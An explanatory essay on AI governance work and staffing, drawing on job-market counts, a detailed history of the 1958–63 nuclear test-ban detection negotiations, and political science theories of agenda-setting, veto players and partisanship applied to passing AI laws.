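# What AI policy needs from political science, international relations and history, and how to recruit it

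## What is AI governance work, and who does it now?

AI governance is the making and enforcing of laws, standards, company rules and international agreements on artificial intelligence. Examples include the European Union's AI Act, American limits on the export of advanced chips, and the rules an AI company writes for itself about when a new model is safe enough to release. People often mention AI governance together with AI safety. In an early research agenda, *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) wrote that safety concerns the technical question of how to build AI, while governance concerns the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. A year later, in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) defined governance more broadly as "the processes by which decisions are made and implemented", which includes informal norms as well as laws.

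### The kinds of work

Research mostly happens at universities and think tanks. A researcher might write a paper comparing several ways for outsiders to check a company's claim that its AI system is safe. Policy development turns a goal, such as making those claims checkable, into a concrete proposal that a named institution could adopt. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that pressed Congress for binding safety laws, described one example in a 2025 appeal for funds. The group wrote a full model bill that would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new government office block a release when an audit fell short. The first edition came out in April 2024. A year later the group rewrote it to rely more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy, so that Republicans could support it. Two senators working on the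 same problem had published a one-page framework in 2023 but, by Green-Lowe's account, never produced a bill.

Advocacy is direct work to persuade decision-makers or the public to adopt a policy. Green-Lowe's two lobbyists tried to meet most of the congressional staff responsible for AI about once a quarter, for half an hour each, and the group logged 406 meetings in under two years. One of the most common questions they heard was what some other group thought of their policy, so an AI lobbyist needs to know the positions of groups such as record labels and open-source developers before each meeting.

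A legislative staffer decides whether a proposal is worth the member's time and then works on the text, including which agency gets the new power, who pays and who can sue. Green-Lowe reports that three congressional offices accepted his group's edits to their bills, on points such as keeping safety officials financially independent. None of those bills passed. State legislatures need such staff too. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), states passed a record number of AI bills while federal policy moved towards deregulation.

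Regulators take over once a law is enacted. The European AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has to decide, among other things, how to test whether a model manipulates people in harmful ways. The French think tank CeSIA is helping with this, according to a mid-2026 essay by its head, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The essay also gives an example from diplomacy, in which officials drafting a ministerial declaration for the G7, a group of rich democracies, had to agree which dangers of AI to name. They included cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but left out loss of human control over AI systems.

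AI companies have their own policy staff. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and White House officials about matters such as export controls and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In a bank or a hospital, by contrast, "AI governance" usually means keeping a list of the AI systems in use and checking each one against privacy law and the organization's own rules.

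### Three disciplines, and experience

Political scientists study how people gain power over collective decisions, how they use it and what stops them. They examine elections, legislatures, parties, courts, government agencies and public opinion, in one country or across many. They typically ask questions such as why some bills with wide public support never reach a vote. A doctorate in the United States usually takes five years or more. Students spend the first couple of years on courses, including a good deal of statistics and often some game theory (the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose), and the rest on a dissertation about one problem. Some political scientists work mainly by interviewing officials or observing a single institution for a long time. The training builds a habit of comparing events by asking what a given event is an example of and how the other examples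 turned out.

International relations is the study of politics where no government stands above the participants. No police force can make states keep the agreements they sign, so scholars study war, deterrence, alliances, trade, treaties and bodies such as the United Nations. American universities mostly treat it as a branch of political science, with the same doctoral training, while in Britain it often has its own departments. Many students skip the doctorate and take a one- or two-year master's degree that prepares them for foreign ministries and international organisations, with economics, regional politics and a lot of practice at writing short memos. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a research programme, describes what political science and international relations could bring to AI. Their contributions include theories of power, interests and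 ideas, work on non-state actors such as companies, and work on "regime complexes", the clusters of overlapping institutions that grow up around an issue with none of them in charge.

Historians reconstruct what happened, and why, from the minutes, letters, diaries, memoranda and newspapers that people left behind. Doctoral students read the existing histories of their period, learn the languages they need to read the sources, and spend long stretches in archives. They learn to ask who wrote each document, for whom, and what the writer wanted the reader to believe. Most historians write about a particular place and time and are wary of general laws. While a political scientist interested in arms control may want two hundred treaties coded in a spreadsheet, a historian is more likely to want to know what instructions one delegation had and who back home had fought over them.

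People learn practical political skills, such as how to get a meeting, by working in a legislature, ministry, embassy, campaign or lobbying office rather than through academic study. Much of what they learn is specific to one place and goes out of date, such as which committee lawyer writes the text, which of a chief of staff's promises are reliable, and when in the budget cycle an office will listen. Green-Lowe writes that the group started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had any political experience. He had studied political science at Yale and law at Harvard and interned for a senator, but he judged that this was too little to choose tactics on, and hired three people who had each spent at least ten years on Capitol Hill.

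Experience can mislead too. Green-Lowe warns that someone who has watched Congress only under divided government may misjudge how it behaves when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. A scholar with data on fifty years of Congresses would be much less likely to make that mistake, but might well not know whom to contact. So evidence that former staffers are good at passing laws is little help in judging whether a doctorate in politics is useful, and vice versa.

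### How the field came to ask for social scientists

In 2018 few people worked on these questions as a field of their own. Shortly before the agenda appeared, Dafoe said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* that "almost a dozen" people were working on the governance problem in the group at Oxford. The agenda opens with a scenario in which a leading AI laboratory concludes that with a big push it could reach superhuman ability in strategically important areas, such as cyber-operations or persuasion, within 6 to 24 months. This raises the questions of what the laboratory and governments should do, and what arrangements would keep firms and countries from racing each other into danger.

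Dafoe divided the research needed into three clusters. The first covers the technical landscape, including what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe. The second, "AI politics", covers subjects that political scientists already study: forms of government, inequality and job loss, public opinion and regulation, international political economy, and international security, including how a race in AI might start and how states might avoid or end one. The third covers what institutions people would choose if they could design them afresh. The plan rests on an argument about externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. The harms from AI could spread across borders and generations, so developers have too little reason to prevent them, and somebody has to build institutions that give them one. Dafoe called the right institutions "plausibly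 close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for handling the risks, a very strong claim that the agenda asserts more than it argues for. If it is even half right, though, people who study institutions have an obvious place in the work. The abstract of Dafoe's Stanford talk, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, draws that conclusion and calls for "the full body of social science and policy expertise".

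In a later essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that housed the group, Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies in the people who do it rather than in their papers. He meant their competence, reputations and connections, and their readiness to improvise when a decision arrives. His example was the failed attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945–46. The novelist H. G. Wells had foreseen atomic bombs in 1913, but no plan written that early could have allowed for the personalities and quarrels that decided the outcome of the talks. Dafoe thought it would have helped to have experts on many subjects who could adapt what they knew and who had the trust of those in power. Hiring such people means looking for both academic knowledge and practical standing, which is a lot to ask of one person.

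Baobao Zhang, a political scientist who worked with Dafoe, made the case to a wider audience during the Covid pandemic. *How social science research can inform AI governance* starts from a survey that the two ran in the summer of 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Each respondent rated five problems, picked at random from a list of thirteen that included surveillance, data privacy and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Respondents thought all thirteen important, but had only low to moderate trust in the organisations that would have to deal with them. People with degrees in computer science or engineering rated every problem less important than other people did. AI governance recruits heavily among engineers, who may therefore misjudge what the public will worry about.

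Zhang's other research had found that many workers underestimate the chance that a machine will take over their job, and that correcting them did not increase their support for redistribution. Few people drafting a policy would guess this, and a plan that relies on workers demanding help once they understand the risk would be flawed.

Asked what a new social science graduate should learn, Zhang put clear writing first, because the same research has to reach academics, officials and companies. The next skill depended on the graduate's speciality, and could be statistics, game theory, ethnography or interviewing elites. Zhang said technology companies, governments and Washington think tanks wanted social scientists, but gave examples and no figures. Zhang's own group was hiring at the time. Dafoe and Zhang were both political scientists explaining why the field needed political scientists.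 Their arguments should be considered on their merits, but they do not measure demand.

### Who does the work now

The biggest body of data on demand comes from job advertisements. In *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025) used records from Lightcast, which collects postings from more than 65,000 websites. They searched American postings from 2018 to 2023 for 72 AI keywords and found 4,457,851. They then searched those for 30 ethics keywords and 58 governance keywords. They found that 388,107 postings asked for ethics skills and 367,439 for governance skills, including 114,913 that asked for both. Counting the overlap once, the total is about 640,000, or a little over 100,000 a year.

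In 2023, 0.83% of job postings in finance and insurance listed AI governance skills, the highest share of any sector. That was up from 0.53% in 2018 but down from 1.04% in 2022. The information sector came next at 0.53%, followed by professional, scientific and technical services, and then manufacturing.

The figure of 100,000 jobs a year overstates the openings for political scientists. The governance keywords included "compliance", "risk management" and "stakeholder engagement", so the count could easily include a bank's advertisement for a risk analyst who knows some machine learning. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully separate specialists from people for whom governance is a small part of the job. The four million figure is also loose. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, later counted only jobs that directly contribute to developing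 AI and found about 1.6 million American postings from January 2010 to February 2026, under half as many over a much longer period.

Compliance and public policy are also different jobs. A compliance officer works for one firm, takes the rules as given and makes sure the firm follows them, and succeeds if it avoids fines and scandal. Someone in public policy works on what the rules should be for every firm, and has to think about who will oppose them, which agency can enforce them and whether they will survive the next election. Compliance already has recruits. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that 77% of surveyed organisations were working on AI governance, and the departments it lists are privacy, legal, security and information technology. There are many of these jobs, but they are very little evidence of demand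 for people who understand legislatures or treaties.

Lobbying is the other large employer. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found from disclosure records that more than 3,500 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists in the United States, reported working on AI issues at least once in 2025, up 168% in three years. The count includes lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, and it treats someone who lobbied on AI once in the year the same as someone who did nothing else. Public Citizen notes that the vast majority of these lobbyists represent corporate interests. The pattern is similar in Brussels. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* repeats figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory showing that, of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and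 one with academics. So practical political experience is not scarce in AI policy as a whole, because companies have hired many people who have it.

Advocacy looks much scarcer among organisations that want stronger rules on AI. In 2025, Green-Lowe used the websites and LinkedIn pages of such organisations in the United States to sort their staff by job title. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, which he rounds down to "at least 3". He left out government employees, most professors and his own staff of ten; counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Some researchers also do a little advocacy, but the ratio was still nearly 3 to 1 when he assumed that each spends a tenth of their time on it at half the effectiveness of a professional. He did not publish the list of names, though he offered to show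 it to people with specific doubts.

People now cite the 3.6 figure as a fact about the field. The CeSIA essay does, for example, but it appears to have taken the figure from Green-Lowe, so it doesn't independently confirm it. In a separate count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) listed 45 organisations worldwide doing non-technical work on AI safety and estimated that they had the equivalent of 489 full-time staff; another copy gives 49 and 500. Adding up the list by McAleese's labels gives 161 people in research organisations and 79 in advocacy, a ratio of about 2 to 1. But the largest label, "governance", covers 223 people and includes both the European AI Office, which is a regulator, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dafoe's old group, which mostly does research. Counting that centre's 40 people as research staff raises the ratio to about 2.5 to 1.

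McAleese guessed at many of the staff numbers, and readers disputed them. One, who works at a Cambridge institute listed as having 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of them should be counted. Another thought the count missed the many people who work on safety without using the label. Researchers outnumber advocates in two rough counts that used different methods, though the counts don't show whether they should.

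Green-Lowe also reviewed the public biographies of staff at five funders of AI safety work: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures. He counted people as political experts if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job spent persuading others to adopt a position. He counted people who came close as half an expert, and people with roughly a year of internships or side projects as 15% of one.

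| Background | People | As political experts | As researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political expertise | 1 | 1 × 100% = 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 5 × 50% = 2.5 | 5 × 50% = 2.5 |
| Incidental political experience | 10 | 10 × 15% = 1.5 | 3 × 50% = 1.5 |
| Mainly academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 × 100% = 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

Green-Lowe concludes that these funders employ almost four researchers for every political expert (19 to 5), and suspects that this is why they prefer to fund research.

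The ratio depends heavily on how the five close calls are weighted. It would fall to 2.2 if all five counted as full political experts and rise to 8.6 if all five counted as researchers. Some of the five were vacancies that Longview was still trying to fill. Green-Lowe did all the coding himself, from biographies that may leave things out. He was also hardly neutral, since he lists four of the five funders, all but the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among those that had turned his group down. He acknowledges that the funders also take advice from outside political experts, whom the census does not cover. Even so, the count of one clear political expert among 31 does not depend on the weighting, and a lot of biographical information would have to be missing for the staff to be balanced.

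The census measures practical experience, specifically in persuading people. A professor who had spent thirty years studying how Congress passes laws would count as a researcher, just like a philosopher or an economist. Neither Green-Lowe nor McAleese recorded what anyone had studied, so their figures don't show how many of the field's researchers already come from political science, international relations or history.

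## What happened when scientists negotiated over nuclear tests in 1958?

Counting people by background does not show whether their background affects the result, but in one well-documented case it may have. In the summer of 1958, the United States sent physicists to Geneva to work out with Soviet scientists whether anyone could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. The two sides agreed on a report in seven weeks. Within five months, new measurements had undermined it, and the treaty eventually signed in 1963 did not ban the kind of test the scientists had found hardest to detect.

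### An offer that Washington expected Moscow to refuse

By 1958 radioactive fallout had made nuclear testing a public issue. On 31 March the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop. The United States was about to start its own series. In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Jacobson and Stein (1966) reconstruct what happened next, using the conference records and interviews with President Eisenhower and most of the American scientists involved. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, apparently drafted the American reply himself, and proposed that technical experts meet to study how to check a ban. When someone asked what would happen if the Soviets accepted, Dulles said this was extremely unlikely. The State Department repeated the offer on 28 April without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, which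 ran the weapons programme and opposed a separate test ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted on 9 May. Nobody in Washington had worked out what to do if the experts agreed on a report.

Few people there knew much about detection either. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had concluded that a ban could work, but the panel had no seismologist, although seismic waves are the only remote sign of a deep underground test. When Bethe briefed the National Security Council, the discussion lasted 45 minutes, and about five of those were about detection.

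Dulles hoped to keep the science separate from the politics. In June he told the press that the experts had "a purely scientific technical job" and that he did not expect them to need political guidance. He was more careful in private, and the State Department wrote a position paper, but the experts received few political instructions. One was to design a system that covered China without naming it, because Washington did not recognise the Chinese government. They therefore asked for a "worldwide" system. Nobody told them the threshold, meaning the smallest explosion the system had to detect reliably. Several scientists had urged the administration to choose a figure, but it had not.

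The Western panel had three American members. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who chaired the panel, was considered neutral on a test ban, Robert Bacher was mildly in favour, and Ernest Lawrence was against. Officials chose them to balance their opinions, which suggests that they did not fully believe the job was technical. The State Department sent three advisers, aged 28, 33 and 43, none of them senior.

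The Soviet side did include diplomats. Semyon Tsarapkin, head of the foreign ministry's section on international organisations, was a full member of the Soviet panel, and the Polish and Czechoslovak teams also included high-ranking diplomats. The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led for the Soviets in the formal sessions and Tsarapkin never spoke there, but the other participants could see that Tsarapkin was crucial in deciding the Eastern position.

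### Technical choices with political consequences

The experts considered four ways of detecting an explosion: sound waves, radio signals, radioactive debris and seismic waves. Underground tests were the hardest to identify, because their seismic signals look much like those of small earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake usually pulls it inwards in some directions, so seismologists can tell the two apart by the first movement on a seismograph if the signal is strong enough to read. The experts had measurements from only one deep underground nuclear test, the American Rainier explosion of September 1957. Its force was 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT and about a ninth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

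The number of monitoring stations, or control posts, depended on the threshold, meaning the smallest explosion the network had to identify. Fedorov proposed a fairly small network. Two young American physicists then calculated that identifying nearly all one-kiloton explosions would take more posts than the Soviets would ever accept. On 5 August William Penney, a British member, presented a compromise based on a threshold of five kilotons.

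| System | Control posts | Underground capability, as the Western scientists estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100–110 | Identifies 5% of one-kiloton, 50% of five-kiloton and 90% of 20-kiloton explosions |
| First Western design | About 650 | Identifies 90% of one-kiloton explosions |
| Agreed system | 160–170 on land, plus about 10 ships | Recognises about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, but few at one kiloton |

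Physicists could calculate how many posts it would take to detect a five-kiloton explosion, but whether the United States could live with undetected tests below that size depended on what weapons a country could develop with small tests, how likely the Soviets were to cheat, and what the Senate would accept. People hoped to develop the neutron bomb, for example, through tests that were probably too small for the agreed system to detect. Fisk saw the difficulty and tried hard to find out from Washington whether Penney's system carried an acceptable risk, but got no answer. He also suggested a report that listed all three systems with their strengths and limits, but Fedorov would accept only one system. On 11 August the two sides settled on Penney's, and for the next three years the diplomats treated its 170 to 180 posts as fixed.

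Collecting debris raised a more obvious political problem. Western scientists wanted to use aircraft because air samples taken in flight gave quicker and more precise evidence than ground stations, but the Soviets were very sensitive about flights over their territory. Under the compromise, a country would use its own aircraft on routes set in advance, with foreign observers on board. This was the only wording the Western scientists sent to Washington for approval.

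The experts estimated that each year between 20 and 100 earthquakes would look just like explosions of about five kilotons or more. They agreed that the control organisation could send a team to inspect the site of a suspicious event, but did not settle how many inspections it could make or exactly what would trigger one, partly because the Soviets objected to Western ideas and partly because the experts ran short of time and data.

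Herbert Scoville, an adviser to the Western delegation, thought the Soviets had conceded more than anyone expected. His account, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, lists three political concessions: the aircraft, the principle of inspection, and 15 to 20 posts on Soviet soil, each with 30 or more staff. Many Americans had arrived suspecting that the Soviets wanted a system they could evade. Scoville reports that every Western representative he discussed this with had changed their mind, partly because the Soviets kept pressing for a system sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton tests. He was judging his own side's work, and Soviet behaviour at a conference is weak evidence of what the government would have done later. Still, his account is hard to reconcile with the idea that clever diplomats had taken advantage of innocent scientists.

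### New data and a theory of muffled explosions

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty based on the experts' report and to suspend American tests for a year once talks began. The diplomats met on 31 October. In the weeks before, the United States had set off more underground explosions in Nevada. Two of them, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), gave useful seismic readings.

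American seismologists concluded from these that they had overestimated Rainier's signal, which they revised from magnitude 4.25 to 4.06. They also found that the first movement had to stand out from the background noise by a factor of three, not two, for its direction to be read reliably. Small earthquakes are much more common than larger ones, so these modest corrections raised the estimate of unidentifiable earthquakes from 20–100 a year to 200–1,000. Carl Romney, the seismologist who had led the analysis, later put it at 700–3,000. Yet the margin of error on a magnitude of this size was 0.4, about twice the correction to Rainier, and the scientists who first briefed the diplomats thought the change fell within experimental error.

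A second problem arose when Edward Teller, a physicist who strongly opposed a ban, asked colleagues to think of ways to cheat. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military, calculated that exploding a bomb in a big enough underground cavity would weaken its seismic signal, perhaps by a factor of several hundred, because the surrounding rock would give under the pressure and spring back. Bethe had presented a paper in Geneva arguing that such muffling could not work. He favoured a ban and knew that Latter's theory would hurt the talks, but he accepted it, so scientists could evidently put their political hopes aside on some questions.

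### The deadlock of late 1959

After months of refusing to consider the new data, the Soviets agreed to another meeting of experts, which ran from November to 18 December 1959. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth 1998) describes how the scientists divided along national lines over instruments, theories and the handling of data.

The scientists argued for weeks about the Benioff seismograph, which the Americans had used to record the Nevada tests. The Soviets claimed that it did not match the instrument both sides had specified in 1958 and that its readings were therefore irrelevant. Barth found that no Soviet scientist defended the Benioff and no American criticised it. Part of the trouble was a drafting error, which the scientists discovered in the second week. The English and Russian versions of the 1958 report gave different specifications, and the only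 American scientist in Geneva who was fluent in Russian had left before the final texts were ready. The Americans built a seismograph to the Soviet reading of the text and set it up in Oklahoma next to one like their own. Within eight hours there was a small earthquake, and the American version performed visibly better, but the Soviets did not change their position.

The quarrel over data concerned the relation between an explosion's yield in kilotons, Y, and its seismic magnitude, M. The Americans fitted one formula to the results and the Soviets, who left out readings that they considered unreliable, fitted another:

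- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

At 20 kilotons these give nearly the same magnitude, 4.95 and 5.07. At one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2, and the gap matters because so many earthquakes have magnitudes between the two. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now said 25,000, and the Soviets said 7,400 and later 3,000. So the two sides disagreed most about small explosions, where they had the least evidence and the answer mattered most to a treaty.

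The accounts differ slightly on how the Soviets responded to the theory of muffled explosions. Barth says they dismissed it as speculation. Jacobson and Stein say they eventually accepted the calculations but insisted that nobody had shown muffling would work in practice, which was a reasonable objection in 1959.

The scientists failed to agree on what should trigger an inspection. The Americans complained that the Soviet criteria would have classified Logan and Blanca as earthquakes, and Fedorov complained that the American criteria would have classified most earthquakes as suspicious. The meeting ended with three separate statements. The British broadly sided with the Americans, except on magnitude and the number of earthquakes. Many of the American scientists came to think that the number of inspections was essentially a political question, as the Soviets had been saying.

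### What the 1963 treaty left out

By mid-1962 better records had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer shallow earthquakes than the Americans had assumed, and they cut their estimate of those above magnitude 4 from about 600 a year to 170. On balance, detecting underground tests looked somewhat easier than most American scientists had thought even in 1958. In August the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other banning all except underground tests. The Soviets rejected both.

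After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the argument over a total test ban was mainly about how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviets offered three. James Goodby, an American diplomat who drafted much of the partial test ban treaty, recalled in interviews collected by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, that the official American position was seven or eight. His colleagues thought they might be able to go down to five, but doubted the Senate would ratify a treaty with three. The Soviets also refused to discuss what inspectors could do once they arrived.

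In July 1963 the three governments settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban required no control posts or inspections on Soviet territory. It ended most of the fallout from their tests, but underground testing continued. In November 1958, less than three months after the experts finished their report, Senator Albert Gore had proposed concentrating on a partial ban.

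### Inexperience, uncertain science or opposed interests?

In *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, the political scientist Robert Gilpin (1962) treated the 1958 conference as a lesson in political inexperience and argued for better ways of bringing scientists into government. He wrote that the Americans in Geneva, "lacking sufficient political guidance, fell into a number of regrettable errors" (quoted in Jacobson and Stein). Kirkus Reviews summed up this part of the book as the "diplomatic duping" of American scientists. Robert Levine, in his review *Mixing Science with Politics*, thought Gilpin's personal position showed most in this part. The book came out just as the gloomy estimates of 1959 were giving way to better ones.

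Jacobson and Stein think the scientific work in 1958 was about as good as the evidence allowed. They object that the scientists committed their government to a single control system and a threshold that nobody senior had chosen. That is a fair criticism, but much of the blame belongs to Washington, since Fisk had asked for a decision and proposed listing alternatives. A seasoned negotiator might have refused to sign without an answer, and would probably have had someone compare the two language versions. The American scientists learned quickly, though. At a smaller meeting in 1959 on detecting explosions in space, they insisted on careful wording and a choice of systems.

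Uncertain science explains why the report aged so badly, but not why the scientists divided by country. When a Senate subcommittee questioned 35 seismologists, geophysicists and geologists in 1958, they contradicted one another on whether underground tests could be detected at all. A year and a half later, the American experts in Geneva were united against the Soviets. They were mostly different people with more data, so the comparison is loose, but uncertainty alone would more likely have produced disagreement within each delegation. Barth found no sign in the records that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had orders to emphasise disagreement. Each side seems to have sincerely interpreted ambiguous evidence in ways that suited its government.

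Opposed interests were probably the main obstacle to a total ban. By 1963 the science had improved and experienced diplomats were running the talks, but they still could not agree on inspections, which the Soviets associated with spying and the Senate considered essential. The American government was also divided, since the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had never wanted a standalone test ban. The scientists' inexperience as negotiators caused a narrower problem. If the 1958 report had given several systems and a range of estimates, the Americans could have presented the new data as a routine update. Instead they appeared to be backing out of an agreement, so the Soviets suspected their motives and the Americans lost goodwill, though nobody can say how much.

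The case is suggestive at best as a guide to staffing a negotiation, because we can't know how the conference would have gone with a senior American diplomat on the panel. The nearest comparison points the other way. Fisk led the American scientists in both 1958 and 1959. In 1959 they had clearer instructions from senior officials and understood the politics much better, but they didn't reach an agreement. Their task was also harder that year, so this does not show that political awareness hurts. The State Department did have three officers with the scientists in Geneva in 1958, but they lacked the rank to get a decision out of Washington. A political adviser without that standing may add little.

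All this concerns practical political experience and authority, so it is hardly evidence for or against hiring people with doctorates in politics or history. The diplomats had gaps in their knowledge too. Jacobson and Stein recommend more "scientific literacy" among politicians and diplomats, and report that some of the scientists found career diplomats less willing than their superiors to learn the technical details. These scientists felt that many of the diplomats believed negotiating technique was what mattered, and knowing the substance might even get in the way of an agreement.

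## What does political science explain about passing and enforcing AI laws?

James Fisk negotiated in Geneva in 1958 without knowing what level of risk his government would accept, because no senior official had decided. Political scientists have spent decades studying why governments put off decisions, what makes them suddenly act, and why a law that passes may still change very little. Most of their explanations apply to AI, though some are much better supported by evidence than others.

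### How an issue gets attention

Legislators can deal with only a few problems at a time, so most problems wait. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of American health and transport policy, is the best-known account of how a problem comes up for action. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) describes its three "streams". In the problem stream, attention jumps from one issue to another, often after a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists slowly work out solutions and get each other used to them. In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the national mood make politicians more or less willing to act. A policy window is the short period when attention, a workable solution and political will coincide.

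If an AI agent shut down a chain of hospitals, several committees would want hearings within days, and their members would want a bill. A group with finished text that names an agency and estimates the cost could give them one, while a group that started its research that week would probably finish after attention had moved on. People with a favourite solution look for problems to attach it to, so a bill on chatbots and children could easily pass instead of one about hospitals. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that most windows of opportunity close before anyone can use them. Kingdon compared people who push proposals to surfers waiting for a big wave, because they can prepare for it but can't create it.

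Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why the same institutions produce decades of very small changes and then a sudden large one. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) review the evidence for their theory, punctuated equilibrium, in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. Governments hand most issues to small communities of specialists in agencies, committees and interest groups. Baumgartner and Jones call a community dominated by one interest a "policy monopoly", and a simple, attractive image of the issue usually protects it. American nuclear power had such a monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. When opponents got people to think about danger and pollution instead, politicians who had left the subject to the experts felt entitled to intervene, and the monopoly began to collapse.

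Crime policy changed even faster. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it rose together as riots broke out in major cities. Baumgartner and colleagues can't say which of the three came first, because each reinforced the others. Congress passed a large crime bill in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

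The best evidence for the theory comes from budgets. The researchers plotted every yearly percentage change in 60 categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2003. They found far more tiny and enormous changes, and fewer moderate ones, than the rough bell curve they would expect if governments adjusted smoothly to events. Other researchers found the same pattern in American states, Texas school districts, Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium. Hearings, newspaper stories and new bills change less abruptly than laws and budgets, apparently because each further step requires more people to agree. So a large number of AI hearings is poor evidence that an AI law is close.

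People see AI in several competing ways, and the view that prevails affects which politicians get involved. The commerce and science committees would handle AI if it were seen mainly as a source of growth, while the labour and judiciary committees could claim jurisdiction if it were seen mainly as a threat to jobs or children. In 2022 Sönke Ehret published a survey experiment in Chile, China, Germany, India and the United Kingdom, in which people compared pairs of algorithms and chose which one to prohibit. They were more likely to prohibit an algorithm if it carried a higher risk of unemployment, collected data secretly or made decisions nobody could explain. Economic and ethical concerns both seem able to increase support for regulation, at least in a survey.

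The two theories imply different strategies for campaigners. Kingdon thought even good ideas need years of "softening up" among specialists. Baumgartner and Jones think radical change can come quickly if an issue moves to an institution where nobody is committed to the existing policy. An AI campaigner who follows Kingdon would spend those years with committee staff and agency officials, while one who follows Baumgartner and Jones might go to a court or to one of the state legislatures that are already passing AI bills. But moving an issue can backfire. Baumgartner and colleagues cite research on European immigration policy in which migrants' advocates won in national courts, but their opponents then blunted those victories by going to the European Union.

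### Who can block a bill

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Some are institutions, such as a president or a chamber of parliament, and others are parties in a coalition. A British government with a majority is the only veto player, while the United States has at least three: the House, the Senate and the president. Change is harder when there are more veto players and when their views are further apart. It is also harder when collective players, such as parties, are more united, because the other side can win over members of a divided party.

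Suppose rules for frontier AI (the most capable models) are placed on a scale from 0 (no duties) to 10 (a government licence before training starts). Present policy is at 1. The House majority would like 3, the president would like 6, and the senator whose vote decides whether the bill passes would like 2. Each accepts any policy at least as close to their preferred point as the present one. The senator will therefore accept anything from 1 to 3, the House anything from 1 to 5, and the president anything from 1 up. Only policies between 1 and 3 can pass, however much the president wants stricter rules.

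| Situation | Policies that all three accept |
|---|---|
| Present policy is at 1 | 1 to 3 |
| An accident moves the senator's preference from 2 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| No accident, but strict state laws have moved present policy to 7 | 5 to 7 |

In the last row, nobody in Washington has changed their mind, but the senator who would have blocked a federal law at 5 now accepts it because it is milder than what the states already impose. This is one reason a company that opposed all regulation may start asking for a federal law. A fourth player who wanted 4 would make no difference in any row, because 4 lies between the preferences of the others. So a campaigner needs to know what each veto player wants as well as how many there are.

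Unlike the example, real bargains involve many scales. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, points out that Tsebelis assumes every player cares equally about each scale and that nobody makes side payments. Without those assumptions, even many veto players could agree easily. The senator at 2 might vote for a policy at 4 in return for faster permits for data centres. People who have worked in the Senate are likely to know what trades that senator would make, which the theory can't predict.

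### How an issue becomes partisan

American gun control was once mainly a subject for crime specialists. In 1977 activists took over the National Rifle Association at its convention in Cincinnati and shifted its focus from sport to fighting gun laws. Over the following decades guns became one of the issues that most clearly divided the two parties.

Politicisation, in this sense, usually starts with politicians and activists. A prominent politician takes a position, rivals see an advantage in taking the opposite one, and donors and activists begin to treat the subject as a test of loyalty. Most voters know little about it and take their cue from their party. In a 2003 experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, American students judged a welfare policy mainly by which party they were told supported it, and its content mattered very little. The political scientist John Bullock found in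 2011 that people given a fuller description of a policy relied on its content at least as much as on the party label. Party cues are therefore probably strongest on subjects that people know little about, such as the technical side of AI regulation.

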